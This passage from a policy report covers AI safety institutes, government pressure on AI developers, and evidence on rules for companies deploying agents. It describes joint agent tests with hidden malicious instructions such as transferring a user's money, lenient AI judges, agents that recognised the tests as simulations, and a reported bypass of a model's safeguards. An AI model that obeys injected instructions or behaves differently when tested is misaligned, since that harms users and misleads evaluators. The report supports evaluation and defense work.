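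Australia's AI Safety Institute is borrowing some of that expertise. Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave as assistant minister for science and technology, that agreements signed in May 2026 gave the institute access to the British and Canadian institutes' testing methods. He also said it had tested frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. The institute's *About us* mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes one with Anthropic that includes work with the institute.

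These arrangements depend on the developers' consent. According to Schwab and colleagues, independent evaluators who test models before release say their access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. A few days may be enough to run a standard set of questions, but building a realistic imitation of a claims department, with policies, invoices and a payment system, would take longer.

Canada plans to expand its institute, which it has renamed the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the National Research Council has also advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. Neither step gives the institute power to act on its findings, and the Australian, Korean and Singaporean institutes also lack that power.

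### The joint tests of agents

The four institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. Participants from nine of the members joined the network's third joint exercise, which tested agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The UK institute led the tests on cybersecurity, and Singapore's led those on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

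For fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They gave the tasks to two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, each with a set of simulated tools. The tools imitated actions such as sending money without carrying them out. There were three kinds of task:

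- A harmful request, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- A harmless request that led the agent to material with a malicious instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the work without carrying out the instruction.
- A harmless request with a hidden risk or a missing detail, such as posting messages from a file when one of them contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password, or asked the user when it needed more information.

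The malicious instruction hidden in a document resembles the insurer's problem with forged invoices. People fluent in each language read the agent's full record, including its reasoning and tool use, and decided whether it had passed.

The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent by language. The smaller one averaged 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35. In an earlier exercise with conversational tasks, some categories reached about 99 percent, but the results can't be compared directly because the models and tasks differed. English results were slightly better overall, but only because of the larger model, and no language was consistently safer across risks. Safety tests in English are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave for a Korean or Francophone insurer.

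The larger model failed more than half of the tasks, but these failures did not necessarily cause harm. In some tasks, an agent also failed if it refused harmless work or could not operate a tool. About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution, and translation errors caused further failures in other languages. The institutes ran each model only once per language. They deliberately used a simple agent with few safeguards to expose the model's own weaknesses, so a deployer who sets tight permissions should see less damage.

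The models are also old. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates the exercise to July 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. When the Korean institute repeated the tests with models of different sizes, the larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tasks.

The exercise also tested whether AI models can judge agents, by having two further models assess the same records as the human annotators. One disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both models were usually more lenient than the annotators, and disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judging models classified the request as harmless.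 Some of the disagreement may reflect borderline cases, on which the annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too.

This is a warning for deployers that want to employ fewer reviewers. The Five Eyes agencies suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against company policy. If such an agent replaced the insurer's six reviewers, the insurer would save most of the 42 hours a day, but the agent might approve payments that a person would have stopped. A second model is safer as an addition to human review, for instance to select some of the small payments that nobody currently reads.

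### What a test result is worth to the insurer

The joint exercise cannot help the insurer choose a model, because Seah and colleagues do not name the ones they tested. That was reasonable, since the exercise was meant to improve testing methods. Deployers need results from tests of a named model and version, run in their own language and repeated after each major update. Publishing these results could show fraudsters which model is easiest to fool, but fraudsters can already try out any model on sale.

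The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is moving slowly in this direction. Its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is about models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide explains how independent testers should choose tests, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what they did. The members plan to give agents particular attention next. Singapore's institute has written about testing a whole system in a realistic environment instead of the model alone, which is closer to what the insurer needs. France's institute advises testers with few resources to start with the decision that a result could change. For the insurer, that might be whether to raise the payment limit from 500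 to 1,000 dollars.

Even with good methods, a limited number of tests cannot rule out a low failure rate. Suppose the insurer tests its agent with 300 forged invoices and the agent rejects all of them. By a standard rule of thumb, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 percent (three divided by the number of tests, at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a fraudster who sent 100 such invoices would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one paid. The fraudster can also vary the forgeries until one works, while the insurer's test includes only the kinds its staff thought of. A daily limit on payments would protect the insurer better than 100 more tests.

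The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. In at least seven of the joint exercise's English tasks, the agent's output indicated that it was treating the setting as a simulation. One agent made up personal data for an application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. The Centre and its partners add that current tests can be sensitive to small wording changes and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

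Testing one company's agent also doesn't show what happens when it interacts with other people's agents. If a customer's agent files a claim, the insurer has no control over that agent's model or instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from Australia's AI Safety Institute, calls the safety of even a single agent an open problem. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, to study how errors and malicious instructions spread between connected agents. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* advises companies to assume that anonymous outside agents might attack or manipulate theirs, and to limit what their own agents can access.

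Tests can therefore help a deployer decide how much to trust a model and notice when an update has made it worse, but they cannot make the model more resistant. This may be enough for an insurer whose agent handles claims over spoiled food. The insurer can tolerate some errors because it can cap each payment, check a sample and compensate customers it has underpaid. A water utility whose agent adjusts equipment is in a much weaker position, because one mistake could harm thousands of people before anyone reviewed it. No test available to the utility could rule that mistake out, so its safest choice is to let the agent recommend adjustments without giving it the means to make them.

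## What happened when importing countries pressed developers

Since early 2025, several governments without frontier developers have put pressure on foreign AI companies. Most wanted a chatbot or image generator to behave differently. In 2026, some also wanted access to a model that its developer had held back, but the US government had more say over that access than they did.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

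The Chinese developer DeepSeek gained many Korean users within weeks of releasing its R1 model in January 2025. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, asked what the company did with their data. DeepSeek conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The company followed the Commission's recommendation and withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

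The Commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had passed users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of ByteDance. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts and had given users a way to keep them out of training. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

The Commission got most of the changes it wanted in about ten weeks, under a privacy law already in force. But those changes concerned how DeepSeek handled data, and the model stayed the same. DeepSeek also publishes R1's weights, so a Korean company could have run the model on its own servers throughout the suspension.

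### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and complained that the companies' replies described measures that relied mainly on users to report abuse. Both governments wanted safeguards that would stop Grok from producing the images at all.

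On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X also stopped users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept its written promises about further safeguards.

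X made the first change worldwide and the second locally. The worldwide change cannot be credited to Indonesia and Malaysia alone, because Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general announced another on the 14th. The change also seems to have affected the service and not the underlying model, because journalists who tested the separate Grok app afterwards could still make such images.

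### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI banned a Canadian user's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible threat. In February 2026, the user carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. When the ban became public, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. No statute allowed him to give the company orders, but he could threaten to propose one.

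OpenAI replied in writing on 26 February. It had broadened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, and it promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

This was a real change in a frontier developer's safety procedures, made within days of a middle power's demand. It also required little of OpenAI, which faced public anger well beyond Canada. The police contact is specific to Canada, while the broader criteria appear to apply generally, and neither changed how the model behaves.

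### Two results of Australian enforcement

In September 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services produced fake nude images, including images of Australian schoolchildren. In November the company cut off Australian users, but people elsewhere could still use the services.

Hugging Face, an American platform where developers publish open-weight models, by contrast changed its terms for account holders in every country after a warning that Australians were misusing some of those models. The new terms require everyone who uploads a model to take steps against its use for child sexual abuse material.

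Both companies probably chose the cheapest way to comply. The nudify company could hardly keep its Australian business and obey the law there, so it left, whereas Hugging Face could apply one new rule to everyone at little expense. But neither is a frontier developer, and Hugging Face's new terms do not change models people have already downloaded.

| Case | Demand | Power used | Company's response | Reach |
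|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Lawful handling of personal data | Privacy law, suspended downloads | Stopped passing on prompts, let users opt out of training | Service, confirmed for South Korea |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | No sexualised images of real people | Blocks on access | Restricted image editing on X | Service, partly worldwide |
| Canada and OpenAI, 2026 | Earlier reports to the police | Public pressure, threat of a law | Broadened its referral criteria, promised a police contact | Company procedure, apparently general except for the contact |
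| Australia and a nudify company, 2025 | No fake nude images of children | Formal warning, possible fines | Left the country | Service, Australia only |
| Australia and Hugging Face, 2025 | Less misuse of published models | Warning, possible fines | Changed its terms | Platform rules, worldwide |

### American trade pressure

Unlike these demands, Canada's digital services tax would have cost large American companies a lot of money. It was a 3 percent levy on certain revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, and the first payments, covering several past years, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada's finance department announced that the government would rescind it, and the talks resumed.

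South Korea made a broader promise in a November 2025 joint fact sheet with the United States, which also covered tariffs and Korean investment there. The two governments committed to ensuring that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital regulation. The fact sheet mentions network usage fees and rules for online platforms, but not the AI Basic Act. Two days before the fact sheet was published, the science ministry had promised a grace period for fines under the Act. The ministry had planned the pause by September, and Korean companies had their own reasons to want it, so the timing suggests but does not show that American pressure played a part.

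The US government has also considered discouraging countries from joining rival groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the draft, its signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the draft does not name China. Its wording could therefore also cover a coalition of importers that set joint conditions for American models. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

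### Who obtained Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. Most of the named partners were American technology companies and banks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. By mid-April Anthropic planned to give British banks access within a week, its regional head said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

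Other countries had to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model and wait. A source told Reuters that Japan's three largest banks expected access by about the end of May (*Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was visiting Tokyo at the time, and he and the Japanese prime minister probably discussed the model, according to a Nikkei report cited in FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic's restricted AI cybersecurity model*.

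The largest expansion came on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not name them. The Financial Times listed Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea among the countries, but not Singapore, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*.

Canada got access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Solomon confirmed in Tech Newsday's *Canada gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing*. The Australian Signals Directorate told Information Age that the expansion included both the government and private companies. South Korea's science ministry got access through its internet security agency, Reuters reported. SK Telecom confirmed that it had also joined the initiative, according to Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led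 security initiative*.

Anthropic set the terms of access, requiring each organisation to meet its security requirements before receiving the model (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It favoured organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia* quotes a spokesperson who called access "tightly scoped" to defenders of critical infrastructure and companies that build or run systems in core sectors. An ordinary home insurer would be unlikely to qualify, but it would benefit indirectly if its cloud company or software vendor used Mythos to find flaws in the products the insurer buys.

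It is hard to tell how much bargaining power helped. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips that AI developers need, had recently invested in Anthropic, and Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that both joined the programme. That fits the view that a position in the supply chain helps secure access. But Anthropic also admitted organisations in countries with no such position, and its stated criteria would have favoured the two chipmakers anyway. None of these governments obtained a say in how Anthropic trained the model or whom else it admitted.

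### Ten days later

The new partners soon learned that an agreement with Anthropic could guarantee little. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two newer models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from both, so Anthropic suspended them for everyone. Its other models were not affected, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

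There are two accounts of the cause. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic understood that this was what worried the government. Officials gave the Washington Post a different explanation, which Asia Business Daily summarised in *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. They said the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic then gave access to about 50 more and took several days to name them. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China. Both accounts could be true, since a government already uneasy about the partners could have seen the bypass as a further reason to act.

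If the second account is right, American suspicion of one Korean company helped cut off partners in every other country. The Korean government had no formal part in the decision. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* described it as still "assessing the situation".

The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit foreign partners to Mythos 5.

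The episode also shows that a developer will add safeguards for a government that can stop its sales everywhere. Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, because every other model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Customers in Seoul and Sydney received the same classifier as Americans, with the same false alarms.

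That took less than three weeks, and even then Anthropic changed a filter around the model rather than the model itself. A quick change under pressure is likely to be a change to the service, so much of the caution about what Canada or Malaysia achieved also applies to the United States.

A home government's control over a developer can also work against safety restrictions. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recalls that in March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought to keep its model out of mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could sue in an American court, and it won a preliminary injunction in one of two cases. Gupta notes that a foreign military customer has no comparable recourse. A foreign insurer that lost access to its model under an export control would face the same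 problem, although its contract might entitle it to a refund.

### What the memorandums oblige

Some governments have signed agreements with developers. Australia's memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, dated 1 April 2026, covers safety, economic research, data centres and support for local companies. On safety, it provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. By its own terms, the memorandum is a statement of intent without legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements (Australian Government, 2026). It also gives Anthropic no advantage in public procurement, so Australia has not traded contracts for cooperation.

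The firmest wording is about data centres. Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centres, but it only intends or hopes to do many of the other things. The only clause about the content of models covers collaboration with the public service. It mentions "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values" but includes no test of whether they do.

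Anthropic's announcement went further than the signed text. Anthropic (2026) said it would share findings with the Australian institute. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) adds that the company promised to take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and that this mirrors its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. A public promise has some value because breaking it would embarrass the company, but Australia could not enforce it. The Australian Government (2026) signed another memorandum under its National AI Plan, this time with Microsoft, on 23 April.

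DigitalToday reported that South Korea's science ministry had linked progress on its own memorandum to the opening of Anthropic's Seoul office. Anthropic (2026) announced both the memorandum and the office opening in mid-June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended. The Korean memorandum is narrower and may be more useful to deployers. It provides for safety tests in Korean with the country's AI safety institute, which could address one weakness of relying on English results. Singapore's closest documented equivalent is the trial of computer-use agents that three government agencies ran with Google.

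Anthropic's commitments to the US government after the June directive are a useful comparison:

| Subject | United States | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Early access to important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff | Technical exchanges; joint evaluations, according to the company | Safety evaluations in Korean |
| Warnings | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports before publication | Findings shared with the safety institute, according to the company | Exchange of information on cyber threats that involve AI |
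| Resources | Dedicated teams and computing power for joint research | A$3 million in partnerships with research institutions | Access to Claude for up to 60 researchers |

The American commitments are also voluntary, but the US government had just shown that it could take Anthropic's best models off the market. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work with the company as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a claim that no Australian or Korean official could have made about their own country's interests.

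### Who learned of the cryptographic weaknesses

Advance warning matters most when a developer discovers something dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

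The US government referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and are unaffected by the weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings then unsettled markets. Britain is a close US ally with a well-funded AI institute. Its cyber security agency still learned of the findings from the US government, and confirmed that they were valid, according to The Record in December 2026.

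There are good reasons to tell few people about such a weakness. Each additional government told raises the risk of a leak before the affected systems are repaired, and the companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also able to start preparing early, and they now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. A foreign insurer whose agent sends bank details across the internet can follow the public advice, but it started later and does not know which algorithms to replace first.

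The memorandums would not have changed this. Australia's contains no duty to report a dangerous discovery. South Korea's provides for exchanging information on cyber threats, but the published description mentions no deadline and does not specify what Anthropic must share. A clause requiring the developer to notify a named agency once it had told its own government would be a modest request, though the US government might well object.

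### From chatbots to agents

Most of the pressure so far has concerned chatbots and image generators. No government in these cases demanded that a developer make an agent more resistant to hidden instructions or less likely to take shortcuts, so the results apply only partly to agents.

The DeepSeek case applies most directly to the hypothetical insurer, because a privacy regulator could ask the same questions about where the insurer's agent sends customers' data and order the same changes. The insurer's privacy assessment would also have to account for the developer's own terms. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

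The threat of a block becomes less believable as agents spread. Indonesians who lost Grok for three weeks could use another chatbot, but a block on the model behind the insurer's agent would disrupt every local company that had built an agent on it.

Filters can change which model answers a request, and this matters more for agents than for chatbots. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A person in a chat can read the notice and decide what to do, but an agent may continue with the older model's answer. An insurer that had tested its agent only on Fable 5 would then be paying some claims based on the output of a model it had never tested. Insurance claims should rarely trigger a cybersecurity filter, but an agent that repairs a company's software could trigger it often.

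The change at OpenAI could help with agents if the company also reported people who used them for serious crimes. It would not help when an honest customer's agent makes a mistake, because there would be nobody to report.

### Which predictions held

People who believe importing countries have leverage over developers expected companies to accept demands that were easy to meet, and to apply some of the changes worldwide. X, OpenAI and Hugging Face did roughly that. No case yet supports the bolder hope that importing countries could affect how frontier models are trained, but it hasn't clearly failed either, because none of these governments asked a frontier developer to retrain a model.

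Leicht expected that if an importing country made costly demands of American companies, the US government would step in and the country would give way. The Canadian tax followed that course almost exactly, within three days. But this is a single case, and a tax is an easier target than a safety rule, because a demand for better safeguards may have allies inside the United States, as the demands on X did in California. The concessions by X, OpenAI and Hugging Face do not count against Leicht's prediction, because they cost the companies little.

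Events this year have partly supported Leicht's advice to secure access first. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada did obtain Mythos Preview, and the June suspension was short and left Anthropic's other models available, so he was right that a complete cut-off is unlikely. But the countries that had secured access still depended on a decision in Washington. A week after the directive, Leicht told the podcast host Tom Reed that if the frontier matters enormously and the Americans are as volatile as some fear, middle powers would have certainty only with a frontier model of their own. He put the cost at about $500 billion over four years and doubted that they would pay it.

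The Grok case is consistent with the prediction that countries have more influence together, since X made its worldwide change while several large jurisdictions were investigating it. But these jurisdictions had not agreed on common conditions, and nobody can separate the effect of their number from the effect of California's authority over X, an American company.

Governments had the most success when they used powers that did not require the developer's consent. South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first reports. These actions quickly changed what people in those countries could use, although they did not fix the models.

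Chatham House had hoped countries would coordinate more after a crisis, and it saw the alarm over Mythos as a rare opportunity for them to do so. So far, countries have mostly dealt with the companies on their own. South Korea, for example, negotiated its own access to Mythos and decided to join a separate cybersecurity group run by OpenAI.

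## Which approaches have measurably changed what deployers do

So far, the published figures on rules for deployers mostly show that companies have set up AI committees, written policies and asked officials what the law requires. There is little evidence that a rule has made companies control their agents better, and even less that fewer people have been harmed. Results should be easiest to show for these rules, because a government can regulate the companies that use agents without needing anything from a developer.

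### Paperwork, controls and harm

If a regulator tells the hypothetical insurer to manage its claims agent more carefully, the insurer might respond with paperwork, such as a policy on agents and a quarterly report to the board. It might add controls, such as blocking large payments in the software or having someone re-decide a random sample of finished claims. Customers care about whether the agent wrongly rejects or underpays fewer claims.

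Changes in deployers' paperwork are the easiest to measure because much of it is public. Controls have to be inspected, since nobody knows whether a shutdown procedure works until someone has tried it. Harm is the hardest to measure because many customers never learn that an agent underpaid them. Complaint counts are a poor measure of harm because they can rise when a new notice tells people how to complain, which would make a useful rule look harmful.

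To credit a rule with a change, a researcher needs a measurement from before the rule, a clear start date, and similar companies that the rule did not cover. Suppose the share of insurers that test model updates rose from 30 to 50 percent in the year after their supervisor wrote to them. If the share among online shops, which have no such supervisor, rose from 20 to 35 percent in the same year, about 15 of the insurers' 20 percentage points would probably have occurred without the letter.

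Most available figures lack a baseline, a comparison group or a clear adoption date. Regulators tend to start counting after they have noticed a problem. A general statute covers nearly everyone on the same day, which leaves no comparison group inside the country. Voluntary guidance has a publication date, but firms adopt it when they like, and the careful ones probably adopt it first.

### APRA's review of large institutions

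In late 2025, APRA reviewed some of Australia's largest banks, insurers and pension funds, but it did not publish how many. All were adopting AI, some to sort insurance claims or process loan applications. Most accepted that APRA's existing standards apply to AI, but few had working procedures for applying them.

Firms had not yet adapted their access controls to agents. Many had no technical block on unapproved AI tools and relied on written policy or on catching misuse afterwards. Few monitored their models continuously, and many audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI, particularly agents. Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses of AI, but few had tested a plan for replacing a critical supplier. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 would have tested such a plan at any firm that ran on one of them.

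APRA's review is better evidence than a questionnaire, because a supervisor can ask for documents and question the people responsible. But it is a flawed baseline, because APRA reports its findings as "few", "some" or "many". If a second review finds that "some" firms have tested their exit plans, nobody outside APRA will know whether that means two more firms or ten. APRA could publish the counts without identifying anyone.

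A review in late 2025 came too soon to judge CPS 230, although its findings on suppliers reflect poorly on binding standards too. The standard already required firms to manage their suppliers, but they had until July 2026 to bring older contracts into line.

ASIC, the financial conduct regulator, published an earlier review, *Beware the gap*, in October 2024. It covered 23 licensed firms and 624 uses of AI as of December 2023. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered bias or fairness to consumers. ASIC asked different questions from APRA, mostly about simpler systems, so comparing the two reviews cannot show a trend.

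### The months since APRA's letter

When APRA published its findings on 30 April 2026, it proposed no new requirements but said it expected "a significant improvement" in firms' ability to monitor and control AI. On 8 May, ASIC, the conduct regulator, called on all its licensees to strengthen their cyber defences (ASIC, 2026).

In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables for more than 600 people from over 380 entities, including suppliers that neither regulates. Their summary, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), reports that participants had seen boards take more interest in AI threats, and that for many the decisive moment was Anthropic's post about the risks of its Mythos model. Anthropic announced Mythos in the same month as APRA's letter. Boards' increased attention is the clearest change, but it has at least two possible causes, the letter and the news about Mythos, and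 participants singled out the news about Mythos, which no Australian regulator controls.

The roundtables led some of the more advanced firms to arrange practical workshops, which was a small change in conduct. Otherwise, APRA and ASIC found high awareness and called for action. They also listed what a firm should be able to show, including rehearsed emergency decisions, tested backups and a record of fixing security flaws promptly. Most of these are controls, so the list would make a good questionnaire for a second round. But it mainly covers attackers who use AI, and would need more questions about the firm's own agents.

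Later statements show little sign of the improvement APRA asked for. In May, APRA (2026) still thought AI was outpacing many firms' ability to manage the risks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* that the Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney had found governance lagging in Australian financial services. In November, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated, according to *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (Wood, 2026).

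That doesn't prove that firms stood still. A supervisor's concern can grow because attackers have improved. In April, APRA described the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what firms can control, and that gap can widen even if every firm improves. A supervisor also has reason not to praise an industry it is pushing to do more. APRA would have to repeat its review with the same questions to show whether firms have changed.

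*APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reported in August that APRA plans to review AI governance. APRA's 2027 stress test will also model disruption from AI for the first time, according to *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026), which reports that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. The test could expose exit plans that would not work in practice. ASIC plans to examine how banks use AI and how this affects customers, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*. That review could come closer to measuring harm.

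### What Australian organisations say they do

The best series of figures on voluntary guidance is the Responsible AI Index, which the research company Fifth Quadrant produces. The National AI Centre, which writes the guidance, sponsors the index. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people online in April and May 2025. All decided or strongly influenced AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. Thirty-seven percent of the organisations used AI agents, and 33 percent had put in place the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, then about seven months old.

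The average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024. With samples of about 400, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The score also includes plans, because an organisation earns two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had implemented none would score 50, which would put it in Fifth Quadrant's "Implementing" segment.

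The result is similar when only implemented practices are counted. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) reported an average of 12 practices out of 38. The 2025 averages for each segment imply about 14 out of 45. Both are roughly 32 percent, so the share of practices implemented did not visibly rise in the standard's first months. The standard may still have had an effect, because the list of practices changed and newer users made up more of the 2025 sample. Organisations with less than four years' experience of AI scored 12 points below the others, so their larger share of the sample could have hidden progress among the rest.

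The survey also found a gap between confidence and practice. Fifty-eight percent of respondents were highly confident in their organisation's mechanisms for human control, but only 23 percent had oversight measures suited to autonomous or self-learning systems, which Fifth Quadrant presents as a gap of 35 points. More organisations, 37 percent, had some mechanism that lets people intervene in AI decisions, and by that broader measure the gap is 21 points. Both gaps are large, but the same respondents reported both their confidence and their organisation's practices, and nobody inspected the organisations.

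Documenting AI development was the most common practice, at 49 percent. Checking a vendor's performance claims was the least common, at 21 percent, even though about two-thirds of the organisations used AI from vendors. That check matters a great deal for an agent like the insurer's, which uses a purchased platform and a foreign model.

Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports on a later exercise in which nearly 250 organisations assessed themselves with an online version of the Index. The results showed a similar order of priorities. Fifty-three percent had engaged their leadership on responsible AI and 45 percent had a risk or governance committee. Only 17 percent had oversight suited to autonomous systems, 20 percent had robust ways to detect problems such as declining performance after launch, and 21 percent offered recourse to members of the public harmed by an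 AI system.

These organisations averaged 44, and Fifth Quadrant takes the closeness to 43 as a sign that the figure fairly describes the country. That is doubtful because the two groups differ in other ways. In the self-assessment, 31 percent of organisations fell in the lowest segment and 21 percent in the highest, compared with 17 and 12 percent in the survey. The self-assessed organisations also rated their own ability at 5.9 out of 10, while the survey's respondents rated theirs at 7.4. People who volunteer for an assessment may have more doubts about their ability.

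Financial services, retail and media were among the highest-scoring industries in the Index in 2025. APRA supervises many financial firms, but retail and media have no comparable supervisor. Although this comparison is crude, a likelier explanation than supervision is that all three industries deal with many customers and have used technology heavily for years.

### Singapore's volunteers

Singapore's figures are smaller and harder to generalise from. The companies that commented on IMDA's agent framework had read it, but they may not follow it. The 30 applications tested in the assurance sandbox are better evidence, because submitting a system to an outside tester is a change in conduct, and it happened partly because of the programme, which matched companies with testers. But some of the companies that volunteered would have hired a tester anyway.

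To learn what case studies of successful projects cannot show, IMDA could compare companies that found a suitable tester with those that applied but did not. It could also publish how many faults the testers found, how many the companies repaired, and whether the repairs passed a second test.

### Questions and silence in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The same day, the government opened a help desk for companies, with experts from bodies such as the country's AI safety institute (MLex, *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect*, 2026). By September the desk had received 461 online consultations, fewer than 60 a month (조, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 2026). Of these, 212 concerned the duties to give notice and label AI output.

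A company that asks how to label its images has noticed the law and may intend to obey it, so these questions are some evidence that a statute gets attention. The voluntary frameworks have no equivalent count of questions. But companies also ask questions when a law is unclearly drafted, and 조 found that they were still confused about labels and high-impact AI after the ministry had issued detailed guidelines.

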